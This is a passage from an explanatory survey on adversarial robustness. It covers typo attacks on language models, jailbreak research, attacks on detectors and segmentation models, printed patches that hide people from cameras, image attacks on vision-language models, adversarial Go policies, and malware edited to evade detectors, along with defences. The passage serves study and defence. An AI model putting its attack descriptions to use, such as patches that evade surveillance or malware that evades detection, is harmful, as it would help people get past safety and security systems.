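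Even random typing errors can cause mistakes. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard in 10% of the words in each question. Across one yes/no task, two multiple-choice tasks and one set of maths problems, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With its reasoning mode on, it fell from 90.5% to 75.8%. Adding phrases such as "um" and "you know" made little difference to the smaller models they tested.

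Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the drop in performance to how language models split text into tokens. A misspelled word breaks into unfamiliar pieces, which the model can misinterpret and which draw its attention away from the rest of the question. Some typos may also change what a question means, so part of the drop may not be due to model errors.

These errors were not chosen to fool the model, so they test ordinary reliability more than adversarial robustness. A typing error also replaces a whole symbol, which is a much larger change than the faint random noise that image networks usually withstand. The evidence on random errors is mixed. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) cites a study in which many language models were surprisingly robust to spelling mistakes and synonyms.

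### Is the problem harder for language models than for images?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacks against language models is making even less progress than research on image classifiers, because the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the change is at most 8/255 and the label is wrong. A general-purpose language model produces free text, and whether that text is harmful is often a matter of judgement. The input also has no natural limit, since developers want the output to be safe whatever a user types.

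Without such a limit, there is no set of allowed changes to use in adversarial training or in a proof. Attacks are also harder to search for, because gradients show how to adjust a pixel slightly but are a poor guide to replacing one word with another. Rando and colleagues note that people still find stronger attacks by hand than programs do. They also report that most chat models produce harmful output under attack despite their safety training.

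Researchers often use another language model to decide whether an attack succeeded, but that model can make mistakes or be fooled itself. Companies also update their models without saying so, which makes it hard to repeat an experiment or compare two defences.

Text classification avoids several of these difficulties. It has a fixed list of labels, and Howe and colleagues could count errors automatically on models that do not change. Limiting the attacker is still difficult, because someone has to decide whether a replacement preserves the meaning. Morris and colleagues showed how much the measured success rate depends on that decision.

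Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the field only looks stuck because it has moved from artificial problems to real ones. They agree that studying real attacks is worthwhile when the potential harm is clear. For scientific progress, they recommend narrow, exactly defined problems, like robustness to norm-limited changes in images. Two such problems for text are robustness to a fixed list of word replacements and robustness to ten added tokens. Solving either would leave a classifier vulnerable to many other changes, but researchers could at least measure their progress.

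## Does robustness carry over to object detection, segmentation and vision-language models?

The small perturbations that fool image classifiers also cause errors in object detectors, segmentation models and vision-language models. Many of these models include a network first trained as an image classifier, which researchers can replace with an adversarially trained one. This makes detectors and segmentation models considerably more robust, but they still need adversarial training of their own. Even then, a detector that is robust to small perturbations may miss a person holding a printed adversarial patch.

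### More outputs to attack, and different scores

An object detector returns a list of objects, each with a class, a confidence score and a box given by four numbers. It usually has a backbone, typically a network trained on ImageNet, that turns the picture into features, and a head that turns the features into boxes and classes. A semantic segmentation model gives every pixel a label, such as "road" or "dog".

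An attacker has more ways to fool an object detector than an image classifier. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, describe attacks that change an object's label, remove it from the detector's output or add nonexistent objects. A detector's training loss has one part for classes and one for box positions, and an attacker can raise either. Zhang and Wang found that raising one part harms both class and position predictions, because both depend on the same backbone network.

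These tasks are also scored differently from classification. Detection scores are based on intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 2 pixels, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. A detection usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

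Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting less confident detections raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) averages precision over levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the classes. The detection scores below use the IoU threshold of 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

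In segmentation, a class's intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to that class, divided by the number that it assigns to the class or that belong to it. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages this over the classes. Suppose 90% of the pixels are background and 10% show a dog. A model that labels everything "background" has a pixel accuracy of 90%, but its mIoU is 45%, the average of 90% for background and 0% for dog.

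### Attacking every object and pixel at once

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) attacks both tasks with the same method. The method assigns a wrong label to every target, which is a pixel in segmentation and a candidate box in detection. At each step, it finds the targets that the network still labels correctly and changes the image to lower the scores of their correct labels and raise the scores of the chosen wrong ones. It stops when no target is labeled correctly, or after 150 steps for detection and 200 for segmentation.

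Detection was harder to attack because altering a picture can produce new candidate boxes, which the detector may then label correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore started from about 3,000 overlapping candidates per picture instead of about 300, so that almost any new box would be close to one they had attacked.

The attack lowered one segmentation network's mIoU from 65.5% to 4.1%, and the mAP of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, from 69.1% to 5.9%. It typically changed each colour value by less than 1/255. Shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbations kept their size the same but made them almost harmless, leaving mIoU at 65.5% and mAP at 68.7%. As in classification, the effect of a perturbation depends far more on its pattern than on its size.

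These attacks transferred well between detectors of the same design trained on different pictures, in one case lowering mAP from 61.1% to 22.2%. The drop was usually only a few points between detectors with different backbones. Even attacks on a segmentation network lowered the mAP of a detector with the same type of backbone from 68.9% to 56.3%. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, later found the same pattern among adversarially trained detectors, with attacks transferring more easily between those with the same backbone than between those with the same kind of head.

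Simple attacks can also transfer poorly between classifiers, so the weak transfer between detector backbones does not show that detectors differ from classifiers in this respect. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a hundred attacks designed to transfer, with a budget of 16/255. A basic step-by-step attack on one ImageNet classifier fooled a vision transformer only 15.7% of the time, while one of the better methods fooled it 70.9% of the time. Xie and colleagues used a simple method and far smaller changes. Adding together perturbations made against four networks lowered the mAP of a detector with a backbone not used to make them from 80.2% to 64.5%.

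### Printed patches

Patch attacks have a different threat model, in which the attacker can change the colours inside a small region by any amount but cannot change the rest of the image. This describes someone who can carry a printed board past a camera but cannot access its files.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch of about 40 by 40 centimetres to hide people from the detector YOLOv2. They placed it on many photographs of people and adjusted its colours to minimise

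$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}.$$

The first term penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, the second penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and the last is the detector's highest confidence that the picture contains an object. The weights α and β set the balance between the terms. At each step, the program also rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees and varied its size, brightness, contrast and noise, so that the patch would still work when a camera filmed it.

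On digital photographs, the patch reduced recall from 100% to 26.5%. Recall started at 100% because Thys and colleagues used the detector's own detections on the unaltered photographs as ground truth. A patch of random noise left recall at 87.1%, so covering part of the person explains little of the drop. A patch that lowered only the "person" score left recall at 77.6%.

The printed patch also seemed to work well on video, but Thys and colleagues judged this by eye. The patch had to be in the right place on the body, and it did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

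Later physical tests confirm that printed patches can fool detectors. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a person from an approaching car. The detector identified the person with more than 90% confidence when they held a blank sheet of A4 paper, but missed them when the sheet carried the patch. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that detectors also missed volunteers who wore its patches while moving around normally. These demonstrations are a poor guide to how often a patch would work in an uncontrolled setting.

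Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, varied the conditions more systematically. They photographed 30 kinds of printed patch in 540 frames. The attack weakened in brighter light and at greater distances. AP for people rose from about 60% close to the camera to 85% at nine metres. Defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) warns that an attack's success on digital pictures can fall sharply in physical settings.

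Most defences against patches try to find the patch and remove it. Zheng and colleagues compared such defences on 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors. The best defence, NutNet, raised the average AP for people from 30.7% without a defence to 76.5%. PAD reached 76.1% but took about 30 seconds per picture, too slow for live video. NAPGuard located patches most accurately but did not protect detectors best.

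These figures come from patches designed to fool only the detectors, not the defences, and Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could bypass the defences to a large extent. In their main test, Faster R-CNN with NAPGuard kept an average AP of 85.8%. When Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, attacked the same type of detector with a patch designed to get past NAPGuard as well, AP was 47.0%, compared with 37.3% without a defence. The two studies used different pictures and patches, but the size of the gap suggests most of NAPGuard's apparent protection depended on the attacker ignoring it.

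### Adversarial training of detectors

Zhang and Wang adapted adversarial training to object detectors. The class loss and the position loss often pull the attack in different directions, so at each training step they made one perturbation to raise the class loss and another to raise the position loss, then trained on whichever gave the larger total loss.

The table shows mAP on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with objects from 20 classes, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

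| Training | Unaltered | Attack on classes | Attack on positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, using the total loss | 38.7% | 18.3% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial, choosing between two perturbations | 48.0% | 29.1% | 31.9% |

The same pattern held on MS-COCO, a larger and harder dataset with 80 classes. For one detector, mAP under attack rose from 2.8% to 16.5%, while mAP on unaltered images fell from 39.8% to 27.8%.

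Li, Chen and Hu found that these and similar results overstated robustness. Earlier tests had used PGD with each step as large as the whole perturbation budget. With steps a quarter of that size, a detector trained by Zhang and Wang's method scored 19.6%, slightly below the 20.7% for one trained simply on the total loss. Another defence, AARD, had a reported score of 41.5% under attack, but with the smaller steps it scored 0.7%, less than an undefended detector. AARD relied on a component that recognised attacked images, but it picked up only large changes, so attacks made of several small steps got past it.

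All these methods started from backbones trained in the ordinary way. Li, Chen and Hu started from a backbone that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, then adversarially trained the whole detector. They updated the backbone at a tenth of the usual rate to preserve its robustness. They also used free adversarial training, which uses each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the network, so training the detector took about as much computation as ordinary training.

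The table shows their results for Faster R-CNN. The attack raises the class loss, which usually did the most damage.

| Test and budget | Training | AP, unaltered | AP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, 8/255 | Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.1% |
| | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5% | 19.0% |
| | Adversarial, robust backbone | 69.7% | 32.2% |
| MS-COCO, 4/255 | Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.1% |
| | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 41.2% | 18.6% |
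| | Adversarial, robust backbone | 49.3% | 25.5% |
| | Adversarial, better robust backbone | 55.4% | 32.4% |

The robust backbone improved both scores, while the choice of head mattered much less. With the same robust backbone, three very different detectors scored 25.5%, 25.2% and 27.7% under attack on MS-COCO. The backbone in the last row had a robust accuracy of 48.8% as an ImageNet classifier, compared with 36.4% for the other. This 12.4-point gain in classification corresponded to a gain of 4 to 7 points in detection, depending on the head.

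Moving some computation from the head to the backbone raised the best score under attack to 33.3%, only slightly more than half of an ordinary detector's score on unaltered pictures. The detectors did worst on small objects. On a stricter score that averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, those with the first robust backbone scored 5% to 7% on small objects under attack.

Detection also lacks a test as thorough as AutoAttack. Li, Chen and Hu did not use AutoAttack because it was too slow on detectors and parts of it work only for classification. They used three versions of a 20-step PGD attack instead, so stronger attacks may lower these scores further.

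### Segmentation

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, reports that many observations about simple attacks on classifiers did not directly carry over to segmentation. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) explain one reason in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. An attacker has to change the labels of 100,000 pixels or more with a single perturbation. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is largest for pixels that the network already mislabels with high confidence, so the attack concentrates on those instead of the pixels that are still labelled correctly.

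Croce, Singh and Hein designed three losses to avoid this. One ignores pixels that are already misclassified. A second also gives more weight to pixels from rare classes, to lower mIoU. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Its gradient shrinks to zero as a pixel becomes confidently misclassified. This would hinder an attack on a classifier, but in segmentation it means that the attack's updates depend mostly on the other pixels.

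The second loss needs a workaround because mIoU depends on all the test pictures together, while an attack alters one picture at a time. For one class, let c be the number of pixels correctly given its label, w the number wrongly given it, and m the number that should have it but do not. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{c}{c + w + m} \;\le\; \frac{c}{c + m}.$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy on pixels of that class, so lowering the average of these accuracies across classes lowers an upper bound on mIoU. An attack can do this one image at a time by dividing each pixel's weight by the number of pixels in its class.

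The full test, called SEA, runs all three attacks for 300 steps and keeps the worst results. Each attack starts at twice the allowed perturbation size and gradually shrinks it, which helps keep the search from getting stuck. On one robust model at 12/255, an earlier attack reduced pixel accuracy to 45.3%, while SEA reduced it to 28.1%. At 4/255, the two attacks reduced it to 88.7% and 88.6%, so the choice of attack mattered mainly for larger perturbations.

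Some earlier defences, however, showed no robustness under the new test. The adversarially trained model DDC-AT had a pixel accuracy of 92.8% on unaltered images and 0.0% with perturbations of size 8/255.

Croce, Singh and Hein then trained their own models, starting from backbones that had received either ordinary or adversarial training on ImageNet. They used a perturbation budget of 4/255, the same budget at which Singh and colleagues had shown how to make ImageNet classifiers more robust. Each cell in the table gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU. ADE20K is a harder collection of scenes.

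| Test | Backbone at the start | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Ordinary | 91.9% / 73.1% | 86.7% / 59.0% | 65.3% / 28.2% |
| PASCAL VOC | Robust | 92.7% / 75.2% | 88.6% / 64.9% | 71.7% / 34.6% |
| ADE20K | Ordinary | 68.0% / 26.1% | 52.2% / 12.8% | 24.5% / 3.3% |
| ADE20K | Robust | 70.5% / 31.7% | 55.5% / 17.2% | 26.4% / 4.9% |

On PASCAL VOC, the robust model lost little on unaltered images compared with an ordinary model, which scores 93.4% pixel accuracy and 77.2% mean intersection over union (mIoU). The ordinary model's pixel accuracy falls to 4.9% at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Pixel accuracy overstates how well the robust models perform, because large regions such as the background count for most of it. On ADE20K, for example, the robust model lost about a fifth of its pixel accuracy at 4/255 but almost half of its mIoU.

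SEA has no attack that works without gradients, so it could overestimate the robustness of defences that hide their gradients. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) re-tested several well-known robust models and found most of them far more sensitive than previously reported. Small objects were often easier to attack even when large ones were robust, which the usual averages do not show.

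Researchers had also overestimated robustness in panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects, because they tested it with weak attacks. A published attack reduced an undefended model's quality score to 12.3%, while Li, Chen and Hu's attack reduced the score of the same kind of model to 1.5%. A model with a robust backbone, trained using their method, scored 20.6% under this stronger attack, while the previous best model had scored 15.9% under the weaker one.

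### Does training against faint changes protect against patches?

Li, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a detector trained against small ℓ∞ perturbations also resists adversarial patches and clothing printed with adversarial patterns. The clothing is a harder test because it covers most of the body and can fool a detector from many angles. The table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision (AP) at detecting people under attacks designed with knowledge of each defence. The clothing tests used computer-generated people placed in real scenes.

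| Defence | Unaltered | Patch | Patterned clothing | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Jedi, which suppresses suspected patches | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| ℓ∞ training with a robust backbone | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

The third row shows results for the method of Li, Chen and Hu, which was not designed for patches or clothing. It did much better against clothing than the defences built for physical attacks, but this benefit depended on the detector. With FCOS, which has a different kind of head, ℓ∞ training lowered AP under the patch attack from 53.9% to 29.9%. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, it raised AP under the patch attack from 2.4% to 23.5%, but AP stayed at about zero against both kinds of clothing.

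PBCAT trains on two kinds of perturbation together. One changes the whole image by at most 4/255. The other changes parts of a patch placed at random on an object by up to 64/255, choosing the parts where the loss is most sensitive. A detector trained on square patches alone scored only 35.4% against the patch attack and less than 2% against clothing, no better overall than one trained normally. Adding the whole-image changes raised these scores to 72.8% and about 20% to 25%, and choosing the sensitive parts accounted for the rest of PBCAT's improvement.

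On FCOS and DN-DETR, PBCAT also beat ℓ∞ training in every test, though its score against one kind of adversarial clothing on DN-DETR was only 16.8%. The physical evidence is limited to four videos of people wearing adversarial clothing. The PBCAT detector found the people in most frames, while the ordinary detector often missed them.

### Certified detectors

Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier by taking a vote among noisy copies of a picture, but boxes have positions, and positions cannot be put to a vote in the same way. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, used the median instead. Suppose a detector estimates the left edge of a box on many noisy copies. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε, the median estimate after an attack must lie between two percentiles of the estimates before it:

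$$\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 36/255, these are the 29th and 71st percentiles. If the estimates at those percentiles are 100 and 104 pixels, no allowed attack can move the median edge outside that range.

The guarantee covers only tiny changes. A 300 by 300 pixel picture has 270,000 color values, so if every value changes by the same amount, an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 covers a change of at most about 0.07/255 per value. Li, Zhu and colleagues also note that certified methods are slow to process each picture.

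Other certificates cover patch attacks. DetectorGuard (2021) uses ideas from provably robust classification. It checks small regions of the picture with a robust classifier and raises an alarm if the classifier finds an object that the detector missed. ObjectSeeker (2023) runs the detector on many partly covered copies of a picture, so that at least one copy hides the whole patch. Zheng and colleagues point out that certified patch defences need strict assumptions about the attacker, such as the size and number of patches. For example, a certificate for one patch does not cover an attack that uses two.

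### Vision-language models

A vision-language model describes pictures or answers questions about them. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes along with the user's text. Many open models use the encoder from CLIP, a network trained to match web pictures with their captions. An attacker can make faint changes to a picture that alter these numbers enough to make the language model give a wrong answer or write a sentence the attacker has chosen.

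Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, replaced this encoder and left the language model as it was. They started from the original encoder φ₀ and trained a new one, φ, to minimise

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \|\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

averaged over ImageNet pictures x. The new encoder should therefore give nearly the same output for an attacked picture as the original gives for the unaltered one. The training needs no labels. Because the new outputs stay close to the old ones on unaltered pictures too, the language model can use them without further training.

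With the new encoder, models under attack wrote much better captions and answered questions more accurately. They also resisted attempts to make them write a sentence chosen by the attacker. They did somewhat worse on unaltered pictures. Accuracy fell more on questions that require reading text in a picture than on general questions, perhaps because recognizing letters depends on fine detail.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) adversarially trains CLIP from scratch on a huge collection of web images and captions, then uses adversarial training again while the language model learns to follow instructions about images. It reports robustness gains of about 30% for captioning and 20% for question answering over earlier methods. Both approaches protect only against changes to the image, so an attacker who can write part of the text can still use attacks that work on language models.

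### How much robustness comes from the classifier?

Li, Chen and Hu's experiments on PASCAL VOC give the clearest measure of how much robustness carries over from classifiers to detectors. Adversarially training a detector with an ordinary backbone gave an AP under attack of about 20%, and starting from a robust backbone raised this to 32.2%. When they froze the robust backbone and adversarially trained only the rest of the detector, it still scored 30.0%, so about 10 of the extra 12 points came from robustness the backbone had learned as a classifier.

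The detector can lose this robustness if its backbone is trained at the full learning rate. With the same training algorithm, this reduced AP under attack to 21.2%, almost as low as with an ordinary backbone. These experiments also don't show that a robust backbone is enough by itself, because the head was trained adversarially in every case.

Detectors that started from an ordinary backbone remained far less robust than those that started from a robust one, even with ten times as much adversarial training. In segmentation, longer training closed almost all of the gap. On PASCAL VOC, a model that started from an ordinary backbone reached pixel accuracies of 88.6% at 4/255 and 71.5% at 8/255 after 300 passes through the data. A model that started from a robust backbone reached 88.6% and 71.7% after only 50 passes. The detection and segmentation studies used different networks and budgets,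 so it is unclear whether the contrast comes from the tasks themselves.

Vision-language models can benefit most from a robust encoder, because the language model needs no retraining. Detectors benefit least when the attack is physical. With a robust backbone and ℓ∞ training, the detector DN-DETR had an average precision of 0.1% against camouflage clothing. Training on both patches and faint changes raised it to 56.8%.

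## Is robustness also hard in game playing and malware detection?

Robustness is also hard in game playing and malware detection. A strategy too weak to beat amateurs has defeated Go programs far stronger than any human, and malware detectors that do well on ordinary files miss malware edited to evade them. Neither attack depends on changes too small to notice. The Go attacker makes only legal moves, and a malware author can rewrite much of a file as long as the program still works.

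### Opponents trained to beat one program

An adversarial policy is a player trained to beat one fixed opponent by steering the game into situations that the opponent misjudges. Early examples beat simulated humanoid robots that played below human level, and those robots might have lost because they lacked skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

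KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who is winning. Before it moves, KataGo uses the network to explore possible continuations, and each step of this search is called a visit. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

They trained their attacker in a similar way, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network but had no access to its parameters or gradients.

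One attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then attacked the protected version and found a deeper weakness. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it.

This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the protected version when that version played without search. Against the original version, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move and 72% of 50 games at 10 million. Searching 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker still loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

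### Why KataGo misjudges rings of stones

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, known as its liberties. Discussing the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer David Wu explained how the network might miscount liberties. Each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long chain, each point can add its own liberties to the total from one neighbour and pass the result to the next. If the chain forms a ring, the total can go round more than once, so five liberties might look like ten and the group would seem safe.

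Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right. In many positions, KataGo's mistake disappeared when Wu edited the board to break the ring, even if the stones inside stayed surrounded. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so learning a more complicated way of counting would rarely help the network.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

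People can copy the attack because it is a general plan, not a sequence of moves. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, enough for a human professional to beat virtually any opponent.

KataGo is much harder to beat in ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), but he received two handicap stones and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The report describes the deciding game as a patient contest for territory. The expert using the cyclic attack could win even after giving KataGo a much larger handicap, although the versions and conditions differed.

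A month later, the former champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could beat top Go programs by playing strange, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the programs nine handicap stones. 三言财经's report, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), gives no win rates.

### Three defences for Go programs

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, Wang and colleagues' attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

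In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. They wanted a program that does not make game-losing blunders a human would avoid, takes a lot of computation to learn to beat, and can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer.

One defence trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The other defence replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. If the weakness came from the original network passing information only between neighbouring points, this change should have removed it.

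The table shows how often new attackers beat each defended program.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on more such positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
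| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, Wu noted that the rule almost never matters in normal play, and that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule is changed. The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so searching longer fixes it more easily than it fixes the cyclic weakness.

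The nine rounds gave partial protection. The separate attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The final attacker kept winning at much higher visit counts, and its training took 26% as much computation as the defender's.

The vision transformer's failure shows that passing information between neighbours cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that always faces an equally strong copy of itself may never explore some kinds of position. This fits Wu's point about rare training data. Wu adds that rings vary enormously in size, liberties and the state of the stones inside, and that the network does not generalise well enough from one kind to another. Most of these differences hardly matter to people.

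A perfect Go player exists in principle. Under the rule against repetition, every game must end, so one could work backwards from the final positions to find the best move in every earlier one. Such a player would be robust, because it would never turn a winning position into a losing one, whatever the opponent did. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for this calculation, and nobody knows how to find such a player. A robust classifier for photographs probably exists too, but its existence is less certain than that of a perfect Go player.

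Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. Finding new attacks takes much more. In the nine-round experiment, it took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

### Average skill in other games

Wang and colleagues cite Timbers and colleagues (2022), who trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, another program that learned Go through self-play. The attacker won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. Go results alone can't show whether other games have the same problem.

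Research on a card game gives some evidence that robustness findings hold for other tasks. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) compared programs that were closely matched when they played each other. When each program played an opponent trained to exploit it, their results differed by 28 percentage points. The researchers trained only one such opponent per program, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap suggests that ordinary matches are a poor measure of how easy a program is to exploit.

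Other researchers are looking for ways to find such weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for game situations in which a program fails and does not need to train an attacker. In cooperative games, a partner trained to cause failure may sabotage the team, which reveals little about the other player. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) introduces a training method that prevents this sabotage and reports that the resulting players cope better with unfamiliar partners.

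### Malware may change a great deal and still work

A malware detector usually converts a file into a list of features, such as its size or whether it contains certain objects, and classifies the file based on those features.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, explain why a norm is a poor limit on an attacker's edits. Malware still works after an attacker adds many instructions that do nothing, which is a large change in any norm, while removing a single JavaScript tag is a tiny change that may break it. Some combinations of features are also impossible to produce. For example, adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so an attacker can't add one and shrink the file without other edits.

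Machine-learning detectors sometimes exceed 99% accuracy on ordinary files, but they do much worse on edited malware. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) describes a test in which harmless-looking edits got malware past several commercial antivirus products, even though the testers didn't know how those products worked.

Malware detectors with added defences can also be evaded. In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025), attacks meant to keep the malware working evaded the proposed defence 24.9% of the time. The true figure may be about 27%, because the calculation seems to make the same deduction twice for files that failed validity checks. Those checks examined the files' structure, which is weaker evidence that the malware still works than running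 it would be.

### Does adversarial training help against edited malware?

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapted the adversarial training formula of Mądry and colleagues to features that are either present or absent. The inner search looks for the most damaging change that preserves the malware's function, rather than one within a box of pixel values.

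*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) found that, of the defences tested, only adversarial training provided significant robustness. It worked best against the attacks used in training. Randomly removing features also increased robustness but greatly reduced performance on unaltered files.

Tong and colleagues showed how much the choice of features matters. They adversarially trained PDF malware detectors with a simplified attack. The attack changed the features directly, with a penalty for larger changes, and did not check whether a working file could have those features. They then tested the detectors with EvadeML, a program that edits real PDF malware and checks that it still works.

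Training on the simplified attack protected detectors that used a file's content and metadata, but not detectors that used the structure of its objects. Training on EvadeML protected both kinds against EvadeML, but the detectors were fragile against other attacks on real files.

*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues that training should use only changes that attackers can actually make, and warns that ignoring this limit may make a detector more vulnerable. Detectors trained on EvadeML generalise poorly, but this need not contradict the paper's advice, because the paper calls for an exhaustive search for possible changes and a single attack program covers only some of them. Such a search is difficult, and any kind of edit it misses may remain a weakness.

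### Features that attackers cannot easily change

Tong and colleagues improved the simplified attack by identifying conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malware. They developed an algorithm to find these features automatically, because standard statistical methods did not identify them. They then repeated the training without letting the simulated attacker alter these features.

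Training with the simplified attack now produced robust detectors of both kinds. They also withstood several other attacks on real files, including some that changed the conserved features. Training on realistic constraints therefore generalised better than training on one realistic attack.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) offers proofs of robustness for two approaches. The first uses only features that are hard for the attacker to change. The second uses features that the attacker can only increase, together with a monotonic classifier, whose suspicion score never falls when a feature increases.

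Suppose a detector adds one point for each suspicious feature and flags a file at three points. Malware that scores four points stays flagged no matter how much the attacker adds to the file, so this guarantee of robustness doesn't require a limit on the size of the perturbation. No equally simple defense works for photographs, because an attacker can both raise and lower pixel values.

The guarantee fails if the attacker can remove a suspicious feature. EvadeML can delete and swap objects as well as add them, so designers can't assume that every feature only increases. A monotonic detector also can't treat added content as a sign that a file is harmless, which may cause it to flag more harmless files.

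The same paper proves that any robust detector can be expressed as a monotonic one if its features are processed in the right way, so requiring monotonicity does not, in principle, rule out the best robust detector. But the processing could be the robust detector itself, so the proof does not show how to find one. The paper's practical method, ERDALT, tries to learn the processing and the monotonic classifier together.

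### Which findings about images apply?

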